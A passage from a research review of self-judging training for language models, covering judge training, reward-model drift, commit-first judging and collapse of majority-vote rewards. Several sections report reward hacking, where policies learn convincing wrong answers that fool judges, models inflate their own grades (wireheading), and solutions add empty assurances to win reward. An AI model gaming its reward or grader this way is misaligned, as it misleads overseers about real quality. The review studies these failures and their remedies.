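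The subtask pairs did the opposite. In the first round, the combined answer was better only 21.1% of the time, so nearly four out of five labels were wrong. Label accuracy stayed below 50% through round 3, was above 50% from round 4 on, and eventually reached 70–80%. Chu and colleagues explain that splitting up a task helps only once the solver can reliably do the parts. The challenger also has to assemble the final answer, which may have been hard for a base model at first.

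They describe the two kinds as complementary, with one providing a useful signal early in training and the other later. That is fair for the run as a whole, but in the first round, with equal numbers of each kind, only about $(87.9+21.1)/2\approx54.5\%$ of the labels were right. By the earlier rule for noisy labels, the signal was 9% as strong as with perfect ones, and probably weaker, because the errors followed a pattern, with half of the data training the judge to prefer a worse kind of answer.

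The damage seems to have been small. Each round gave the judge only eight training steps of 64 pairs each, at a low learning rate. A simple improvement would be to leave out the subtask pairs until spot checks show that most of their labels are right, although the checks would bring an outside judge into the loop.

Results on RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models, suggest that the judge didn't learn to reward length or elaboration instead of quality. This was another risk, because a combined answer may be longer or more elaborate than a single attempt. Over the ten rounds, the judge's average accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The gain was largest on the hardest pairs, from 85.1% to 89.9%. In those pairs, the better response is written in a plainer style than the worse one. Accuracy fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.7%, on the easy pairs, where the better response is also the more elaborate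 one. If the judge had been learning to favor elaborate answers, its accuracy should have fallen on the hardest pairs and risen on the easy ones.

### Ten rounds of gains

With Qwen3-4B-Base, J-Zero's scores rose through all ten rounds. The average on tests with checkable answers went from 44.9 to 54.4, and the average on open-ended tests went from 9.6 to 20.8. The 8-billion-parameter version improved by similar amounts, from 50.7 to 58.6 on the checkable tests and from 13.2 to 23.4 on the open-ended ones.

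About two-thirds of the small model's open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where its length-controlled win rate rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. Its score on a creative-writing test rose from 20.8 to 30.4, but its win rates on two sets of Arena-Hard prompts remained below 5%. A Qwen model graded AlpacaEval, so these win rates shouldn't be compared with those graded by GPT-4.

J-Zero changed its judge more often than meta-rewarding did, but it did not clearly train its policy for longer. Its solver trained for 15 steps in each of ten rounds. If each step used 128 tasks, as the stated batch size implies, that is about 19,200 tasks in total. Meta-rewarding's four rounds covered 20,000 prompts, and DPO went over those several times.

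Chu and colleagues compared J-Zero with two other methods that generate their own tasks. One of them, R-Zero, samples several answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. This works for mathematics but not for essays, since no two are the same.

The other method uses no judge at all. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, have one model write a question with a hint, and another answer the question with and without the hint. DPO then trains the second model to prefer the answer it gave with the hint. The first model earns its reward from how much the hint changes the second model's view of its unassisted answer $a$:

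$$\delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi(a_t|q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t|q,h,a_{<t})\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $h$ the hint and $T$ the number of tokens in the answer. If the hint lowers the typical probability of a token from 0.5 to 0.4, $\delta$ is about 0.22. A high $\delta$ is supposed to mean that the question was hard and the hint useful. But a confident, wrong hint could change the probabilities just as much, because $\delta$ measures the size of the change and not whether it was an improvement.

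In Chu and colleagues' tests on the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero raised the open-ended average from 9.6 to 12.7, and G-Zero raised it to 10.9. Both peaked in the second round. For every method, they stopped training when the average on either group of tests began to drop, and kept the checkpoint from just before the drop. This is a reasonable way to find the best model, but a run with one unlucky round might have recovered if training had continued.

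### What the judge's training added

J-Zero's main advantage over those two methods is that it has a trained reward model and they don't. Comparing J-Zero with a version of it that has a frozen judge is more informative. All results below are for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Judge | Checkable tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model before training) | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8B, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
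| 8B, trained on role-asymmetry pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| 8B, trained on subtask pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| 8B, trained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B, trained on both | 52.62 | 22.33 |

Training with a frozen 8-billion-parameter judge gained 6.8 points on open-ended tests, and training the judge as well added 4.4, for a total of 11.2. On checkable tests, training the judge added only 1.7 of the 9.5 points gained. So most of the improvement came from the ordinary method of scoring a policy with a fixed reward model, combined with a supply of suitable tasks.

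The timing supports the case for training the judge. The two versions scored about the same for three rounds, then the frozen version leveled off while the full version kept rising. That is when the training should start to help, because subtask labels became mostly right in round 4.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the solver had reached the frozen judge's ceiling, where the judge could no longer tell good answers from bad. A stale judge could produce the same pattern, in which case training it on any fresh answers might help, even if they were no better than the solver's own. The result for role-asymmetry pairs fits this second explanation, because those pairs contain nothing above the solver's level and still added 2.3 points. Training the judge on fresh answers labeled by the original frozen judge could help separate the two explanations.

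Each row seems to come from one run, and the results for the 3-billion-parameter judge are a reason for some caution. With both judges frozen, the smaller one led to an open-ended score 3.2 points higher than the larger one did, a gap nearly as big as the benefit of training the larger judge. Either reward models of this kind differ in ways that have little to do with size, or results vary a lot from run to run. Training the judge helped at both sizes and on both groups of tests, so the benefit is less likely to be only luck.

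The method helped much less when the model was already instruction-tuned. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct went from 44.1 to 46.0 on tests with checkable answers and from 17.0 to 17.3 on open-ended ones. The Qwen models had no instruction tuning, so some of their large gains may have come from learning to respond like an assistant, which the Llama model could already do.

### A judge with outside training

J-Zero starts without any tasks or example answers, which is why its full title includes "from Zero Data", but its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that had already learned a great deal about human preferences. To train that model, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*) had people check a small set of preference pairs using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled many more pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples, and further filtering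 left 26 million pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks.

By comparison, ten rounds of J-Zero gave the judge about 5,000 new pairs. The judge was already strong, and training inside the loop adjusted it to the solver's latest answers. It also came from a different model family and was twice the size of the smaller policy, so J-Zero is neither purely self-judging, in the sense used for the loop of Yuan and colleagues, nor strict self-improvement.

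Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested a version in which one base model plays all three roles. That would be the more direct successor to meta-rewarding. It might also be much harder, because a weak judge would have less to rely on during the early rounds, when many labels are wrong.

### Training a critic on checkable tasks

Problems with known answers can also provide labels for training a judge. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used them for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model it released in 2025. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 compares pairs of its own responses using written rubrics, and the resulting ranking supplies the reward.

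K2 first learned to act as a critic from public and in-house preference data during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating the critic with the model's latest attempts at tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. On its website, Kimi describes this as using verifiable rewards to improve the estimation of non-verifiable ones.

This keeps the critic up to date without relying on its own judgments, which was the weak point of the meta-judge. A program that runs code won't start giving the same work higher scores over time. But it can only correct the critic on tasks that have right answers, and it isn't clear how much of that learning carries over to judging stories or advice. One reason for doubt is that the self-scoring model of Lu and colleagues judged much less accurately when it trained on reasoning problems without preference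 data. Kimi's announcement gives no comparison with a frozen critic.

Under two of the rubrics, the critic marks down responses that open by praising the user or explain why they are good answers, both of which are easy ways to impress a judge. The rubrics also discourage disclaimers and hedging, and the developers accept that K2 may therefore sound more certain than it should. Updating the critic on mathematics would not fix this side effect, because the critic would be applying the rubric correctly.

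Later systems train the judge more directly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the policy as the judge for tasks that are hard to check, and applying reinforcement learning to its judgments as well as its responses. The developers say this needs only a small set of varied human annotations. Their largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the approach is practical at scale, but the finished model doesn't show how much the judge's training contributed.

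Training the whole judge may not be necessary. *EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge's parameters fixed and trains a separate model to write the criteria for each question. That model is rewarded when its criteria lead the judge to rank pairs of the policy's responses correctly. The improvement is then in written criteria that a person can read, which would have made a drift toward generous scoring easier to notice.

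The choice of judge may also matter less than these methods imply. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model with rewards based on an evaluator model's answers to questions about its responses. Performance depended much more on which model wrote the responses than on which one evaluated them, and letting the current policy evaluate itself did not noticeably hurt. But those experiments mainly tested whether a changing judge does harm, while the case for J-Zero is that a changing judge helps once a fixed one has stopped being useful.

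## When does the judge's score rise while the answers get no better?

The judge's score rises without any improvement in the answers when the judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer, the policy learns to write them, and nothing outside the loop corrects the judge or the policy. In one experiment, a model judging its own answers to school math problems came to accept 94% of them when only 20% were right. But the model had to answer without reasoning first, and the gap nearly closed once it could reason.

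### A check the judge never sees

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without seeing the official solutions. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model on these preference pairs using DPO. Zhou then compared the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions with the official solutions. Neither the judge nor the reward used this check, so training could not optimize for it.

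Averaged over three runs, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share that was correct went from 0.209 to 0.202. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy hardly changed.

The model solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason in writing. Its accuracy here was 20% because Zhou turned off its reasoning mode and had it return only a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. Zhou did this so the model would make many errors without any change to the task or the judge.

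The judge also had little space to work through the problem. It was prompted to solve the problem independently, but its reply was limited to 256 tokens and had to give the score before the explanation.

### The judge–truth gap

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and $m$ the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that it rejects). The judge accepts a fraction $1-m$ of the correct answers and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

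$$p=a(1-m)+(1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives

$$p-a=(1-a)f-a\,m$$

In one of Zhou's runs, the false-positive rate after training was 0.906 and the false-negative rate was 0.035. With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap is $0.80\times0.906-0.20\times0.035\approx0.72$. The gap averaged 0.735 over all three runs.

Most of this gap existed before training, when the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers, which gives a gap of about 0.51. Training raised that acceptance rate to about 90%.

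Since $f$ can't exceed 1 and $m$ can't be negative, the gap is never larger than $1-a$. A judge can overrate a model that is right 20% of the time by up to 0.80, but one that is right 90% of the time by at most 0.10. If acceptance and accuracy are measured at the same time, this bound always holds, because no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers. Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but that is true only if $a$ is the accuracy before training, since the bound then assumes that training won't make the answers worse.

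| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no written reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3 8B, no written reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3 4B, written reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3 4B on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

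When Zhou let the models reason in writing, accuracy was 0.76 to 0.88 and the gap was only 0.086 to 0.125, but the judge was still poor at catching mistakes. In the table's third row, it accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept. The false-positive rate is therefore a better measure than the gap of whether a judge can catch errors.

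Accuracy can also be low without any such restriction when the task is hard. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write programs for recent coding problems with no limit on its reasoning. About 30% of the programs passed hidden tests, and the judge–truth gap was 0.275 before any training. Zhou then had the model write 16 programs per problem and kept the one its own judge rated best. This raised the gap from 0.20 for a single program to 0.588, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Choosing among samples differs from training on them, but both favor answers that the judge rates highly.

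### What made the score rise

Zhou repeated the training but rewarded answers that matched the official solution instead of answers the judge accepted. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy then changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 0.03. With the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. So the judge's reward caused the inflation, not DPO.

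In this control, even a perfect reward raised accuracy by only three points over such a short run, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is weak evidence that self-judging can't teach a model anything.

The same network writes and judges the answers, so acceptance could have risen just because the judge became more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the wrong answers the network gave to 128 test questions before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The number of wrong answers barely changed. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before, so this wasn't the growth in length seen in the original self-rewarding loop.

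Other models were also more likely to accept the new mistakes. The share of wrong answers accepted (the false-positive rate) rose from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3 14B. Requiring the Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma judges all to accept an answer gave a false-positive rate of 0.55. If their errors were independent, the rate would be the product of their individual rates, $0.906\times0.568\times0.918\approx0.47$. It was higher because the three judges tend to accept the same wrong answers.

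With this panel as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge that had no part in the training rose from 56% to 85%.

When Zhou used Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs, which used the same procedure with different random seeds. In those three, acceptance rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, while accuracy stayed near 0.24. In the other two, acceptance ended at 0.60 and 0.64. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a setup is safe. Llama 3.1 8B showed a weaker effect, probably because it was a strict judge that accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

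### Making the judge answer first

After training, a judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even though it had been told to work out the problem itself and reject an answer when unsure.

Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first worked. It had to write "My answer:" followed by its solution before making any comparison, and it could accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even with the policy's answer still visible in the prompt. Hiding that answer gave nearly the same rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

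A wrong answer can pass this test only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the one it is checking, and it solves a share $s$ of the problems, then

$$f\le1-s$$

With $s=0.93$, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.07, and it is usually much lower because two wrong answers rarely coincide. The judge that was only instructed to recompute had a rate ten times this limit. Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer swayed the judge, and that committing to an answer first removes this influence.

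That may be right, but the comparison probably also changed how much the judge reasoned. The committed answers were correct 97% of the time, far more often than this model's answers in the short format, so the judge must have had room to reason. The difference is explicit in the Gemma experiment, where the ordinary judge had 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems itself had 2,048 and its reasoning mode on. Giving an ordinary judge the same room to reason would show how much of the improvement comes from committing.

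The coding experiment gives some idea, since its judges seem to have had thousands of tokens even for ordinary verdicts. When an 8-billion-parameter judge chose among 16 programs, committing first cut the gap from 0.378 to 0.227, a much smaller improvement than in school mathematics.

The method also stopped the reward from inflating during training. In three runs where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the model learned little from the reward.

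### When the judge can't solve the problem

Committing first requires a task with an answer that a program can match, which rules out essays and advice, at least until someone finds a good substitute for matching. It also requires a judge that can solve the task. On the coding problems, committing first raised the gap for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

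Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python functions in 12 batches of eight, and the best two from each batch served as starting points for the next. Half of a function's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate hidden tests measured whether the function worked. Gozel counted a function as fooling the evaluation if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

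| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 fooled it | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the faulty functions merged ranges that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge cited the line responsible as a reason for a perfect score. Committing first eliminated this error.

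It backfired on the duration task because the judge's own solution accepted badly formed text, and selection led the functions to copy that mistake. In one run, the functions ended up passing 0.667 of the hidden checks, the same as the judge's solution, while their evaluation score was 0.99.

Gozel suggests having the judge solve the task a few times first and testing its solutions. This costs pennies and is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that it predicts the outcome is mixed. Neither of two judges solved the duration task in three attempts, which is consistent with the failure on that task. But Opus solved the interval task only once in three attempts, and committing first worked in both runs. If its true success rate is one in three, the chance of two good committed solutions in a row was only one in nine, but three attempts are too few to establish that rate. The smaller Claude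 Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time and was also much harder to fool as an ordinary judge, so a bigger model isn't always the safer choice. The experiment covered only four small tasks, two of which left no room for error, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

A judge that can solve the problem could also supply its answer as a training example, so this remedy helps most when the policy has to answer quickly and the judge can take longer. The remedy also makes the reward measure agreement with the judge's own answer, which is safe only when that answer is usually right.

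The majority-answer rewards described earlier measure only agreement, so a model can earn full reward without being right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worked out the correct results to a chemistry problem and a physics problem, then answered 0 to both because all its samples agreed on 0. He et al. found that a Qwen model trained this way stayed stable on 128 problems or fewer but collapsed on 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to parameters that the problems share. As the training set grows, each problem's own preference develops more slowly, while a shared habit, such as favoring one particular answer, is reinforced by every problem and has more time to become dominant. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*,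 largely prevented collapse on competition mathematics by adding a bonus for rare answers. They chose problems so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. The bonus raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 samples from 56.1% to 71.0%, but lowered the accuracy of single answers from 48.1% to 36.5%. Because the bonus treats correct and incorrect answers alike, it can keep a correct minority answer among the samples but can't make it the most common one.

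### A collapse after real progress

Zhou's model never improved much, but a model can also make large real gains and then lose them. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on GSM8K with its current version as the judge. Each solution was followed by the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as in a run that used the official answers.

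The researchers then kept training long after accuracy had leveled off. The reward went on rising, but accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, and included assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Current accuracy is a weak safety margin because it can fall during training. When a model is right 90% of the time, the judge's score can exceed the model's true accuracy by at most 0.10. That limit rises if training makes the answers worse, and a judge that responds to confident wording can reward those worse answers.

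Adding judges didn't prevent the collapse. Averaging the rewards from the policy and three frozen models of other families made the reward smoother, but the policy still found phrasing that most of them rewarded. Training with some single frozen judges also led to a decline after an early peak, so the failure can occur even when the judge doesn't change.

Showing the judge the correct answer before asking whether the solution was right did help. Doing this in 10% of prompts kept accuracy stable, and doing it in 1% allowed only a slight decline.

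The researchers think that these prompts anchor the judge's idea of correctness, which would explain why one prompt in a hundred is enough. The form of the reward may also matter. As an invented example, suppose that late in training the judge gives "Yes" a probability between 0.95 and 0.99 for every solution to an ordinary problem. The rewards then differ by at most $\log(0.99/0.95)\approx0.04$. If the judge can see the correct answer, it might give a right solution 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, a difference of about 4.6, or more than 100 times as much. This training method doesn't rescale rewards within a group, so one such prompt could affect the policy as strongly as the other 99 together. The effect would depend on the policy still getting some answers right, because a model that had already collapsed would produce only wrong solutions, with little difference between their rewards.

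Some self-judging runs recover without known answers. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on Countdown, the number puzzle from earlier, with the model checking its own solutions. Around step 200, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as the policy started to exploit them, but they then improved again while the true success rate kept rising. The puzzle's arithmetic is easy to check, which probably made the judge's mistakes harder to exploit for long. The wording of the judging prompt still mattered, as it did for Simonds and colleagues on the same puzzle. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

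### When the judge itself changes

In Zhou's experiment, most of the score inflation came from changes in the answers. Changes in the judge can also inflate scores, most directly when training rewards the judge for giving high ones.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had a model write an answer and then grade it, and used the grade as the reward. Because the model was trained on both the answer and the grade, it could increase its reward just by learning to write higher grades. Llama 3.1 8B did this when summarizing news articles. Its average reward reached about 0.95, while its measured accuracy stayed at about 0.05. A copy trained separately with a reward from an outside measure had an accuracy of about 0.20.

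In a version where the model still graded itself but the grade did not affect the reward, it overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Both figures may be partly due to the accuracy measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary can share few of them, so even an accurate grade could look inflated. The difference in accuracy between the two copies is better evidence that using the grade as the reward led to worse summaries, although the copy with an accuracy of 0.20 had trained on this same measure. Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the model only had to say whether a film review was positive or negative.

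The meta-judge's growing preference for high scores, described earlier, is a less direct version of the same problem. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) illustrates the drift with a toy model small enough to measure exactly. A small network writes sequences of four symbols from a set of eight, giving 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. A second network, the judge, scores them and keeps training on what the first one produces. In the basic version, true quality rose in the first round and then stalled. The judge's scores kept rising, although its ranking of the outputs agreed less and less with the true ranking.

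Freezing the judge kept its ranking much more accurate, with a final correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.45, but average quality rose only from 1.59 to 1.61. Updating the judge once every ten policy updates raised average quality to 1.91. Drift therefore wasn't the only thing limiting quality, even in this toy model. The policy had also settled on a few outputs so quickly that it tried few others. Sarr's model has no language or prompts, so it can't show how often real judges drift this way.

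### More decisive, but no better at moral judgment

A judge's errors are easy to count in mathematics, but for open-ended questions researchers have to look for side effects on other tests. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) did this for moral reasoning in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, to find out whether rewarding a model for arguing well would also make it judge well.

They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. They asked for an argument about each dilemma from each of five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism. The policy, a small Gemma 4 model that they call 4B, wrote eight arguments per prompt. The judge, which was always the current policy, then compared every pair in both orders, making 56 judgments. Arguments that won more often earned higher rewards, and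 a pair counted as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order.

A tournament like this has no overall score that can rise, because one argument's win is another's loss. The researchers instead looked at which writing style the reward favored. The policy used "must" and "should" far more often, wrote shorter sentences, and gave fewer explanations beginning with "because". Features of style that earned higher rewards also tended to become more common.

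The next table compares the model before and after training on tests that were not part of it.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

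The model became more consistent and more direct, but no better at moral judgment. It was about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story, and slightly more likely to accept a questionable premise. The model itself scored the tests for hedging and framing, but scores from a frozen 31-billion-parameter Gemma model changed in the same direction. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8) on the fables, the only test here with a clear right answer.

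Consistency was also easy to get without training. When the researchers put four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt, its verdict changed on only 2.1% of the ambiguous dilemmas. But with those examples it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases, so consistent verdicts don't show careful reasoning.

The training made the model more consistent when it gave advice but less consistent when it compared arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested it as a judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments written and rated by people. The share of pairs without a clear verdict rose from 33.5% before training to 47.3% after, mostly because the model changed its choice more often when the order of the arguments changed. On pairs where it gave a clear verdict both times, it agreed with people 82.4% of the time before training and 82.2% after.

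The researchers trained each version of the model only once, but two variants, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning, showed the same split between consistency and judgment, which makes a fluke less likely. The researchers did not train a policy against a fixed judge, so the shift in style may come from rewarding argument quality in general rather than from self-judging. No one rated the trained model's arguments, which may well have improved even though its moral judgment did not.
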